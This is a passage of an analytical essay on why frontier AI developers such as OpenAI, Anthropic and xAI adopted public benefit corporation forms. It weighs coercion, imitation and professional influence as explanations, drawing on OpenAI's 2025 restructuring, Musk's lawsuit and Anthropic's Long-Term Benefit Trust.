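California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. The next day, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection and OpenAI completed its restructuring. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the company had made "several changes" as a result of nearly a year of talks. The officials' conditions let the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoint and remove the public benefit corporation's directors and halt the release of a model. SoftBank then paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment on 26 December (SoftBank, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025).

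The table below is based mostly on the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the conversion. The statement compares the old structure, the December plan and the outcome.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the business | Partnership, later a limited liability company | Delaware PBC | Delaware PBC |
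| Nonprofit's power over it | Direct control of management | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints the directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | None | None |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | About $130 billion, or 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |

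Investors got the profit caps removed and received ordinary shares. The officials preserved a good deal of the nonprofit's control, though less than it had before. The nonprofit also lost its claim on profits above the caps and its right to govern AGI, which the coalition Not For Private Gain regarded as a core part of OpenAI's founding purpose. The coalition still judged the result a substantial improvement on the December plan.

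### Why both sides could accept a PBC

DiMaggio and Powell expected an organisation to grow more like those it depends on. OpenAI's investors pushed it toward being a normal company with normal stock, while the attorneys general pushed it back toward the charity it had been. The theory barely covers organisations under conflicting coercive pressures, but OpenAI ended up with a form that gave each side what it cared about most.

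A PBC can issue ordinary shares and pay unlimited returns, and investors already knew the form because Anthropic had it, as Axios pointed out. It appealed to the officials because it already gave the mission a place in the charter and in the directors' duty. An ordinary corporation controlled by a nonprofit was also possible, but the officials would have had to add the mission to a form not designed for one.

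The officials did not consider the PBC sufficient, however. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The ordinary PBC duty to balance the two applies to everything else. Jennings and Bonta would hardly have needed this exception if they had trusted the balancing duty to protect the mission in the decisions that mattered most to them.

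OpenAI also had some influence over what the officials asked for. Jennings described "a long and intensive negotiation", and Bonta's agreement records OpenAI's jobs, tax revenue and commitment to keep its headquarters in California. An official who wants a company to stay has less freedom to dictate to it. The employers Edelman studied likewise helped to define what counted as compliance with the law they were supposed to obey. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that some critics thought the agreement had many gaps.

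### OpenAI had already chosen the PBC

The PBC cannot simply be a product of this compromise, because it was already in the December plan, before the officials had won anything. One key difference in the May 2025 version, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), was that the nonprofit would keep control.

The attorneys general can take credit for the nonprofit's place above the public benefit corporation (PBC), but not for OpenAI's choice of the PBC form. According to Jennings's announcement, she opened the review on news that OpenAI planned to turn its nonprofit into a PBC. The announcement is slightly unclear on this point because it also says that, after the officials' prompting, OpenAI decided it would "instead create a separate public benefit corporation", which could suggest that the form was their idea.

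It is not clear that investors wanted a PBC in particular. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reports that OpenAI promised its October 2024 investors it would become a PBC within two years, whereas Reuters described the condition only as becoming a for-profit outside the nonprofit's control. If Transformer is right, the PBC form was part of the deal. But OpenAI more likely proposed it, because it would be odd for incoming stockholders to demand a duty to weigh other people's interests against their own.

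OpenAI may also have shaped its December plan to guard against a legal challenge before anyone had made a demand. Its lawyers must have known that an attorney general could challenge the transaction, and a successor company with the mission in its charter would be much easier to defend than one without it. This is a reasonable guess, and Jennings's review was already eleven weeks old when OpenAI published the plan, but the timing is equally consistent with the board believing in the form or following other companies. OpenAI wrote in December that a PBC would let it raise money on conventional terms "like others in this space", which suggests imitation. Only the board's deliberations from 2024 could show how much each consideration counted.

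Compulsion therefore best explains the feature that makes OpenAI most like Anthropic, a separate mission body that elects directors. OpenAI had tried to remove this feature and kept it because two officials had the power to object. Compulsion also explains the end of the profit cap well, but it explains the PBC label least well.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, tried to achieve the petitioners' goal through the courts. He accused Sam Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaking a promise to run OpenAI as a nonprofit, and in November 2024 asked a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to block the conversion until the case was decided.

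In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. Musk's case depended on whether the early donations had created a charitable trust, a binding obligation to use the money for a particular charitable purpose, and the judge called that question "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake, and the legal scholar Joseph Grundfest, in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), read the opinion as a sign that the conversion plan might have "a serious flaw".

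Two months later OpenAI restored the nonprofit's control. Altman reportedly told journalists that the lawsuit had nothing to do with it. The reporter for Fortune (2025) was sarcastic about this denial, and Altman would have been unlikely to credit a rival in any case. The suit probably did make the December plan riskier, because OpenAI would have had to complete the deal with a charitable-trust claim unresolved. But both OpenAI and Delaware named the attorneys general as a cause, and neither named Musk.

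Musk, too, had treated the approval of the two attorneys general as decisive. In a court filing that presents its side of the dispute, OpenAI (2026) quotes his earlier request that the judge stop the conversion "[a]bsent such approval." Once the attorneys general had raised no objection, the request lost its basis. By OpenAI's account, Musk did not try to block the revised deal when it became public in September 2025, and did not ask to undo it until April 2026, three weeks before the trial. He then asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board. OpenAI replied that under California law only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can seek to remove a charity's director, and that the judge had already ruled that Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf.

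After a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury decided on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The time limit was three years, and the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its obligations (Fortune, 2026). Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and promised to appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

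No court therefore ordered OpenAI to adopt, keep or give up any corporate form. The case would have tested the structure much more severely if Musk had won the last remedy on the list, because undoing the October 2025 transaction would also have undone the PBC.

### Developers that nobody compelled

Anthropic took the same legal form in 2021 without any comparable pressure. It had never been a charity, so no attorney general had charitable assets to protect. Its founders had no large investor to satisfy yet and could have chosen an ordinary corporation without objection. When the company added its trust in 2023, it gave trustees a growing share of the votes that would otherwise have belonged to stockholders, so any pressure from investors should have worked against that decision. There is no public evidence that an investor or an official required either step.

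xAI is an even clearer contrast. It gave up its benefit status in 2024 and faced no review like Jennings's, which lasted more than a year. The difference is that OpenAI had accepted donations as a nonprofit and xAI had not. An official who supervises charities can hold a company to a mission that it adopted as a charity, but has no comparable authority over a PBC that started out as a business.

Of the five developers that have held the label, only OpenAI adopted it under documented outside pressure, and it is unclear whether that pressure led it to choose this label. Coercion cannot explain why the five resemble each other, unless investors privately pressured the others.

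No law appears to require a frontier developer to be a PBC or to give board seats to a trust. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires a PBC or a trust, and both cover companies based on the computing power they use and their revenue, so they apply to Google and Meta as much as to Anthropic and OpenAI.

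These laws are plainly coercive pressure, and they will probably make the developers' safety documents more alike, because they set out what those documents must contain. They cannot explain the corporate forms, which existed before the laws did. The laws also apply equally to companies with and without a mission trust, so they give neither a reason to change its form.

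## Do developers copy one another?

When OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025, Anthropic had been one for four years, and xAI had adopted the status and dropped it. OpenAI therefore had rivals to copy. But the order of adoption is weak evidence of copying, because companies that share lawyers, investors or problems would also adopt the same form one after another.

The theory suggests better evidence of copying. A company under mimetic pressure would probably name the rivals it was following and adopt their form when it did not know what would work. Its documents might repeat the rivals' wording. It would also change little about the form, because adapting a form carefully to its own needs takes most of the thinking that copying is supposed to save. Any one of these signs could have another explanation (lawyers often reuse wording), but all four together would be hard to explain without imitation.

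### OpenAI's references to its peers

OpenAI named its rivals when explaining its choice of a PBC. In December 2024 it justified the planned PBC mainly by investors' need for "conventional equity", and mentioned but did not name other companies using the form. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control and published a letter to employees in which Altman called the PBC "the standard for-profit structure for other AGI labs like Anthropic and X.ai". He also cited the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, and concluded that the form made sense for OpenAI too.

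Calling the public benefit corporation (PBC) "standard" overstated how common it was. Anthropic, Inflection and Thinking Machines Lab were PBCs at the time, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were not, and xAI had given up the status a year earlier.

Altman's letter also contains an argument that does not depend on imitation. He wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong ones. A cap matters most if one company captures enormous profits, and it puts a company at a disadvantage when investors can buy uncapped shares in a competitor. This is a reason to switch to ordinary stock, but it does not explain the choice of a PBC, because an ordinary corporation can issue such stock just as easily.

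There is less sign of uncertainty, at least about the PBC form itself, because OpenAI's founders had known of it for years. In counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged that in September 2017 he had his wealth manager register a Delaware PBC called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. The founders were then arguing over a for-profit arm. Musk wanted to be its chief executive, own most of its equity and control most of its board. The others refused because, by OpenAI's account, they objected to his control. The filing records no objection to the legal form.

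Two years later OpenAI's founders chose the capped-profit partnership. According to Transformer's *Who will 'control' OpenAI?*, Brockman has since said they preferred it to a PBC because it legally bound all commercial activity to the nonprofit's mission. So OpenAI had considered the PBC and found it too weak before Anthropic existed. By 2024 OpenAI needed far more capital, and a rival had shown that a PBC could raise it.

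### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

Musk's company X.AI Corp. was formed in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023) from SilverFlume, the state's business portal. It became a benefit corporation the following month. The press noticed only around the end of the year, after the company had released its chatbot, Grok. The Decoder reported that the move mirrored the structure of OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison was wrong about OpenAI, which was still a capped-profit company under a nonprofit, but it shows that observers already thought the leading labs shared a form.

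A Nevada benefit corporation must send its shareholders a yearly report on the public good it has done. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Benefit Corporations* chapter, the company's own board prepares the report and an outsider writes only the standard, although The Decoder described the report as an outsider's assessment. xAI never delivered one, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarises an August 2025 CNBC investigation. xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation for little more than a year, so probably only one report fell due.

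xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024. Nevada law allows this only if two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares approve, including classes that otherwise have limited voting rights, so the company's investors presumably knew. The public did not learn of it until CNBC's report fifteen months later. CNBC also pointed out that a month after the change xAI began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, over which the civil rights organisation NAACP later sued. It is tempting to connect the two events, but the law would only have required xAI's directors to consider the environment, and they could have considered it and installed the turbines anyway.

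People kept describing xAI as a benefit corporation after it had given up that status, including its own lawyer, Marc Toberoff. *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025), filed on 22 May in Musk's case against OpenAI, listed xAI as a co-plaintiff and "a Nevada benefit corporation". CNBC concluded that Toberoff seemed unaware of the change. According to a footnote, the judge had restricted which parts of the complaint he could amend, and he had carried over most of the rest. That partly excuses the error, but the earlier version dated from late 2024, when the description was already out of date.

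OpenAI made the same mistake. Its counterclaims of April 2025 describe xAI in almost the same words as Musk's complaint, so its lawyers may have reused his description. In May the lawyers told California's attorney general that xAI was a Nevada PBC, citing a profile on Tracxn, a commercial database of start-ups.

xAI had been an ordinary corporation for about a year when Altman held it up as an example. OpenAI had evidently not checked whether xAI still had the legal form in question, whereas a company trying to learn from a rival's form would have asked how it had worked out. If this was imitation, OpenAI was copying the form xAI was reputed to have. That is roughly what Meyer and Rowan would predict, because in their theory organisations adopt what everyone believes a proper organisation has.

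The episode also shows that a company can give up a status it held for legitimacy without losing that legitimacy right away. xAI did not announce the change, and it kept whatever credit the label brought until a journalist checked the state's records.

xAI has since moved further from the form. It bought Musk's social network X in March 2025, in an all-stock deal that Fortune (2026) put at $33 billion. SpaceX, his rocket company, announced in February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, as Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, reported, and xAI became its subsidiary. OpenAI's counterclaims describe Musk proposing a similar home for OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, when he wanted Tesla to absorb it and serve as its "cash cow".

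### The three stated purposes

The companies' public-benefit purposes are worded differently, which suggests that they did not copy one another's charters. Anthropic's purpose, according to its account of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. xAI's, as The Decoder quoted it, was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment", judged as a whole.

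| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company undertakes | Responsible development and maintenance | To ensure a result | To create an impact |
| Technology named | Advanced AI | Artificial general intelligence | None |
| Who benefits | Humanity | All of humanity | Society and the environment |
| Qualification | Long-term | None | Material, positive, taken as a whole |

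xAI's purpose has no significant word in common with the other two. It comes straight from the Nevada statute, which defines "general public benefit" in those words and makes it a purpose of every benefit corporation in the state. A bakery in Reno could have the same clause. The statute also lets a company name a specific benefit, and one of its examples, promoting the sciences or the advancement of knowledge, would have suited a company that its lawyer described as existing to speed up scientific research. If xAI named one, The Decoder did not report it. This is the clearest case of adoption without adaptation, but xAI took its wording from the legislature and not from a competitor.

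The stated purposes of Anthropic and OpenAI both name the technology and mention benefit and humanity, but they differ in substance. Anthropic's concerns how the company does its own work, while OpenAI's concerns an outcome for the whole world. That outcome also depends on what every other developer does, and a director would find it harder to say whether any particular decision served it.

OpenAI cannot have taken its phrase from Anthropic. In its 2015 founding statement, OpenAI already wrote of benefiting "humanity as a whole", and by its own account it adopted the present wording in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed. If either company borrowed the phrase, it must have been Anthropic, whose founders were former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also could not choose new wording for the PBC, because its agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) requires the PBC's mission to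 be identical to the nonprofit's. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, the company's certificate names that mission as its public benefit because the attorneys general insisted.

OpenAI has moved away from "safely", the word in its mission statement closest to Anthropic's "responsible". Its tax filing for 2022 described AI that "safely benefits humanity", but a form filed in late 2025 left out "safely" (Ebrahim, 2026). The change is modest, because OpenAI had used the new text as its public mission since 2019. It had also revised the mission in its filings before, replacing advancing digital intelligence with building general-purpose AI in the one for 2021 (Fortune, 2026). Still, a company modelling its purpose on Anthropic's would probably not have dropped "safely".

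### A reason or a justification?

Altman may have named Anthropic and xAI to defend a choice OpenAI had made for other reasons. The timing fits this reading. OpenAI announced the PBC in December 2024 and named its peers more than four months later, when it had to explain a change of plan to its staff and the public.

OpenAI's choice of precedents fits too, because it varied with the audience. To its employees, OpenAI cited two AI labs, one of them xAI, and an admired clothing company. Ten days later, its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), addressed to an official who supervises charities, cited Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company behind Firefox. That letter also mentioned xAI, but as one of the well-funded competitors without a charitable mission that might leave AGI in the hands of a few.

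People justify themselves with reasons they expect their audience to accept, so Altman's letter is decent evidence that by 2025 the PBC had become the respectable form for an AI company, whatever the board's reasons were. Directors know they will have to explain their decisions, which makes an option that is easy to defend easier to choose. Anthropic's example also helped in a practical way because, as Axios noted, investors already knew the form.

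OpenAI took little from its rivals. It did not copy Anthropic's trust. Its December plan gave no mission body control over the company, and the nonprofit that now has control is older than any rival's PBC. Imitation could explain why OpenAI chose the PBC label, and perhaps why the choice seemed to need so little argument.

Copying does even less to explain the other developers' choices. No other frontier developer was a PBC in 2021, so Anthropic had none to copy. xAI could have been following Anthropic in 2023, but OpenAI alleges that Musk had registered a PBC of his own in 2017. If that is right, his earlier choice explains xAI's at least as well as Anthropic's example does.

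### Borrowed language

Two scholars have looked for imitation in the companies' language, which gives much more text to compare. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) applies DiMaggio and Powell's theory to the name of Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI. In this method, a model judges possible answers against a written list of principles, and Anthropic trains the model on those judgements, so it needs fewer human ratings. Abiri calls the choice of the word "constitutional" isomorphism. People already accept constitutions as a proper way to limit power, and on this view Anthropic hopes some of that acceptance will carry over to its product.

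This stretches the theory, because the passage that Abiri quotes from DiMaggio and Powell is about organisations that model themselves on similar organisations in their own field, and a nation state is not similar to an AI company. The evidence of motive is also thin. Abiri infers it from the word "constitution", which engineers might choose simply because a document of ruling principles resembles one. Abiri also doubts that the bid for trust will succeed, because a constitution gets much of its authority from a political community that recognises it as its own, and a company wrote this one.

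The way Anthropic chose the document's contents, as Abiri describes it, is closer to the imitation that DiMaggio and Powell had in mind. Anthropic openly drew on rules that DeepMind had written for its chatbot Sparrow, Apple's terms of service and the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It then adapted what it had borrowed by testing which principles changed the model's behaviour in the way it wanted. In a separate experiment, it asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles or propose their own. Nobody can test a charter the way Anthropic tested its training rules, which is one reason to expect companies to copy charters more directly.

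In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) doubts that imitation can fully explain even a close resemblance. Barkett compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and confident in tone, while Amodei's is about ten thousand words long and hedges much more. Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each author denies being a prophet but makes prophecies anyway, presents powerful AI as the next step in human history, mentions risks without weakening the optimistic picture, and makes companies like his own seem indispensable without discussing their commercial interests.

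Barkett accepts that copying may be part of the explanation, and that in a young and uncertain field it can be sensible for competitors to tell the same story. But the two companies compete directly, profess different attitudes to risk and have every reason to sound different. They do sound different, but their arguments work in similar ways. Barkett attributes this to the position the companies share. Both develop a technology they call momentous, with few rules to govern them and a public suspicious of their motives, and any company in that position needs to explain why it should be trusted.

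The same reasoning could apply to charters. Two companies that must both reassure the public while raising billions might each adopt a for-profit form with a mission in its charter, without either having studied the other. Sociologists would still call this isomorphism, because a shared environment produced the similarity, but not mimetic isomorphism.

The evidence for Barkett's explanation is slight, however. It rests on one scholar's reading of two essays, one by Altman and one by Amodei. Barkett acknowledges that there is no comparable company to use as a negative case, since only OpenAI and Anthropic combine a frontier position with such strong claims about safety and the fate of civilisation. The essays are not independent evidence either, because Amodei worked at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic, and he and Altman could have learned to argue this way there.

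## Do shared founders, lawyers and professional circles spread the forms?

Amodei is one of many people who learned the business at OpenAI and then founded a rival. Normative pressure spreads through such moves and through the professionals companies hire. This influence is fairly easy to trace because people change jobs on known dates and lawyers put their names on their work.

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" to start a new project. It credited him with setting its research direction alongside Ilya Sutskever, and promoted Mira Murati to senior vice president. All three have since founded companies of their own.

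| Company | Founders from OpenAI | Left OpenAI | Company began | Kept from OpenAI | Not kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues | Around the end of 2020 | Early 2021 | Written mission; people without a financial stake help choose the board | Nonprofit parent, profit cap |
| xAI | Elon Musk | 2018 | March 2023 | Stated public purpose, until May 2024 | Nonprofit parent, profit cap |
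| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | June 2024 | Safety mission, in the company's name | Mission body (none announced) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, John Schulman and others | Schulman in August and Murati in September 2024 | February 2025 | Stated public purpose | Nonprofit parent; a board that can outvote the founder |

### What the founders took from OpenAI

Dario Amodei was well placed to carry OpenAI's structure elsewhere. According to Time, he had written most of OpenAI's charter, the document that commits the lab to developing powerful AI safely. The six people who left with him had worked together for years, some at Google Brain before OpenAI. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a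 powerful technology. Some added that Amodei and Altman did not get on.

Anthropic's founders did not copy the structure of OpenAI, the company they had left. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent and never capped its investors' returns, and even the directors its trust elects owe duties to stockholders. It did keep OpenAI's principle that people with no financial stake should have power over the board. At OpenAI those people sat on the board of the nonprofit above the company, while Anthropic made them a kind of stockholder, able to elect directors through the trust.

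That idea is older than the trust. Anthropic dates it to its first investment documents, in 2021, which provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Lawyers improved the design in the meantime. The founders were therefore reacting to OpenAI as they had known it in 2020, not to the crisis of November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and took him back five days later.

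Sutskever was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, and he apologised within days for his part in it. When he left in May 2024, Fortune (2024) interpreted his statement as suggesting that safety was not the reason. His new company has not announced a similar board. Murati chose a PBC but reportedly gave herself a deciding vote on its board. Musk lost an argument over control of OpenAI and later started a company that he controlled.

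Time reported that Anthropic's founders wanted to do things differently after their experience at OpenAI, which supports seeing the company's structure as a response to what had gone wrong there. Applying that explanation to the other three companies is a guess. None of the four has a nonprofit parent like OpenAI's, and those that chose the PBC did so before OpenAI became one. If the PBC label spread between these companies at all, it spread to OpenAI from people who had left it.

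### The lawyers who wrote the PBC statute

The spread of the benefit corporation from state to state is a much clearer case of professional influence. Bill Clark, a lawyer at Drinker Biddle, drafted a model statute and promoted it with B Lab. Most states followed the model closely, according to *Social Enterprise Innovation* (Murray, 2014). Delaware wrote its own version after eighteen months of lobbying and negotiation.

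Frederick Alexander, a Delaware corporate lawyer, says in his biography on a bookseller's site (AbeBooks' *Frederick Alexander*) that he prepared the first drafts. He was managing partner of the law firm Morris Nichols from 2012 to 2015. A later profile by Sustainable Brands lists him as holding three roles at the same time: B Lab's head of legal policy, counsel to Morris Nichols, and member of the state bar's council on corporation law. He therefore belonged to the campaign for the form, a firm that could advise companies on it, and the professional body whose support the legislature would want.

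No legislator voted against the bill, and the governor signed it on 17 July 2013. Delaware News' *Governor Markell Signs Public Benefit Corporation Legislation* (2013) quotes the chair of that council, who offered the bar's help to companies that wanted to use the law. The same day, the governor promoted the form to chief executives and investors in New York, accompanied by Alexander and Leo Strine, the head of Delaware's business court. In its announcement, which did not mention AI, the state promised that the form would help companies attract talent and resist short-term thinking.

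These lawyers made the form available, and by 2021 it was an ordinary option for any founder with a competent corporate lawyer, but founders still decided whether to use it. Safe Superintelligence could have used the same statute but has not announced benefit status, and thousands of start-ups remained ordinary corporations. xAI used Nevada's law, which came from the other branch of the campaign. That law has the features of Clark's model, including a "general public benefit", while Delaware requires a company to name a specific benefit of its own.

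### Who designed Anthropic's trust

John Morley, who teaches law at Yale, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the Silicon Valley firm Wilson Sonsini, helped design Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They described it in 2023 in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, which many corporate lawyers read. They worked with Noah Feldman of Harvard Law School and Seth Berman, through the consultancy Ethical Compass Advisors. Feldman had advised Anthropic from the earliest stages and told Time that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried anything exactly like the trust.

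Anthropic's lawyers designed its trust by combining devices that their profession had developed for other clients, including the purpose trust and the special share. The designers explain that sitting trustees choose their successors much as a hospital's directors do. A founder without such advisers would have been unlikely to think of a purpose trust, so the profession clearly shaped the result. But this account comes from the people who were paid to design the trust, and they attribute its purpose to the founders.

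Anthropic was cautious about spreading the trust to other companies, writing in 2023, "We're not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate." Its announcement was therefore not proselytising in Powell's sense, though the designers' article did present the model to other lawyers. No other frontier developer has announced a trust like it since. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, still described "a novel capital and corporate governance structure."

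By then the company, its co-founders and the trust had separate lawyers. Bar & Bench's *Which law firms are advising on Anthropic's IPO?* (2026) lists Wilson Sonsini for the company, Cravath for the co-founders on governance, and Cleary Gottlieb for the trust. Morley, who had been the company's lawyer when he helped design the trust, was now advising the trust alongside Cleary.

Wachtell Lipton is OpenAI's longtime outside counsel, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Turns to Wachtell for Latest Fundraising Round* (2026), and advised it on the 2025 investment led by SoftBank. In the restructuring that made OpenAI a PBC, Pillsbury (2025) advised Delaware's attorney general and Arnold & Porter (2025) represented Microsoft. None of these firms appears among Anthropic's known advisers. This is only modest evidence against the idea that a shared law firm spread the forms, because firms announce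 only some of their work and lawyers read one another's published documents.

Thinking Machines Lab, xAI and Safe Superintelligence have not publicly named the lawyers who advised them on their choice of form, so any claim that lawyers steered that choice would be speculation.

### What the safety community contributed

Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of people worried about AI's risks, and many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. In a March 2022 Future of Life Institute interview, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Daniela Amodei said that some of the company's 35 or so employees identified as effective altruists, while others cared more about immediate harms.

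This community does not seem to have had a favourite corporate form before 2021. Its best-known research groups were nonprofits or university institutes, which did not need to attract billions from investors. OpenAI's charter described how the lab should behave but did not cover how directors were elected. Daniela Amodei said Anthropic's founders did "quite a lot of research" before choosing the PBC, which they would not have needed to do if their colleagues had already agreed on a form.

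The safety community did supply a reason for wanting protection. Anthropic's case for the trust starts from externalities, the costs or benefits of a transaction that fall on people who are not party to it. Customers and workers can bargain with a company over what they pay or receive, but the general public cannot. Anthropic therefore argues that the larger the effects on the public, the less one should rely on a board that answers only to stockholders. This reasoning is standard economics and would also apply to a chemical plant. The safety community's influence appears in the situations the trust is meant for, such as deciding whether to test a model for catastrophic risks before racing to release it.

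It also supplied some of the trustees. The first five included Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI about a month after Amodei, and Zach Robinson, who ran Effective Ventures US, an umbrella organisation for effective altruist projects. The others led the RAND Corporation and two global health and development charities. A speaker from Anthropic said in a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, that the company had selected trustees for their experience and influence in the public benefit sector. Christiano resigned before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

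It is much less certain that recruits asked for any of this. Daniela Amodei recalled that both investors and people who wanted to work at Anthropic saw the PBC as an attraction, but she did not say that anyone had made it a condition, and the interview ended with an appeal for job applicants. When Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Data Center Dynamics, Schulman, who made the same move that August, said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Neither is on record as citing the charter as a reason for moving.

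Pay probably matters more to most recruits than the PBC label. Fortune (2026) reported that newer labs struggled to match the six- and seven-figure cash packages at Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and that recruits might see the newer labs' stock options as riskier. In January 2026, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left Thinking Machines Lab for OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup*, 2026). Both companies were PBCs by then, so a difference in label can't explain the moves.

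The community has since split over Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". More than a hundred people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously, a demand about research that doesn't depend on who elects the directors. The clearest case of insiders fighting for a corporate form is still the former OpenAI employees who asked two attorneys general to stop the company's conversion. Shared convictions motivated them, but they exerted influence through officials with legal power, so the pressure on OpenAI was coercive.

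### Common descent or diffusion?

Two companies can be alike because the same people founded both (common descent), or because members of a profession carried a practice between companies with no founders in common (diffusion). Either can look like normative pressure, since in each case people bring ideas they acquired elsewhere. Diffusion would suggest that new developers will keep adopting these forms, whereas common descent would suggest that the forms won't spread beyond companies founded by OpenAI's alumni.

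If the form spreads by descent, through founders who leave OpenAI, a new company should resemble OpenAI as it was when they left and should have the form from its first day. If it spreads by diffusion, companies with no connection to OpenAI should adopt it, and there should be evidence of how it reached them: a shared law firm, a recruit from an earlier adopter, or identical passages in their charters.

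Anthropic was a PBC from the start, as descent predicts, but OpenAI had a different form. Anthropic's founders wanted to protect a mission because of their shared past, and lawyers gave them a way to do it. They cannot have copied the PBC from another frontier developer, because none had adopted it yet, though it had already spread through many other industries.

Schulman is the person most likely to have brought the PBC form to Thinking Machines Lab, possibly from Anthropic. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, spent about six months at Anthropic, and was on Murati's team when the company was announced (Bloomberg Law's *Former OpenAI CTO Murati Unveils Plans for New AI Startup* (2025)). Murati could equally have learned of the form at OpenAI, which published its own plan to become a PBC seven weeks before her company launched, or a lawyer could have suggested it. Thinking Machines Lab did not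 copy from Anthropic any body that could outvote its founder, so at most the PBC label spread.

xAI fits neither explanation well. Musk left OpenAI in 2018, before it had a for-profit arm to imitate. If he did register a PBC of his own in 2017, as OpenAI alleges, he did not need to learn of the form from anyone at Anthropic. The stock wording that xAI took from Nevada's statute gives no sign of a carrier either.

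Inflection AI comes closest to an independent adopter. Its first chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, had co-founded DeepMind and never worked at OpenAI, but his co-founder Reid Hoffman sat on OpenAI's board when they started the company in 2022. None of the five developers that have held the label was entirely outside OpenAI's circle, which supports the view that they inherited their motive from it. This is weaker evidence that they inherited the legal form, which the founders' former employer did not have.

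The certificates of incorporation could narrow down where Thinking Machines Lab got its corporate form. If its purpose clause or share classes follow Anthropic's wording, the source is probably a shared lawyer or Schulman. If the wording is generic, the company may simply have picked a standard form that Delaware lawyers had offered since 2013.

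## What else could explain the choice, and how would one tell commitment from signalling?

A founder who feels no pressure to conform can still choose a public benefit corporation because the form is useful. It might let directors refuse a profitable but harmful act, help the company raise money, attract staff and customers, or protect the founders from their own stockholders. Any of these reasons could work alongside isomorphism, since a founder who wants the form for a practical purpose may still have learned of it from a rival or a lawyer. But the reasons lead to different expectations about which companies adopt the form and which give it up.

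### Refusing profitable but harmful acts

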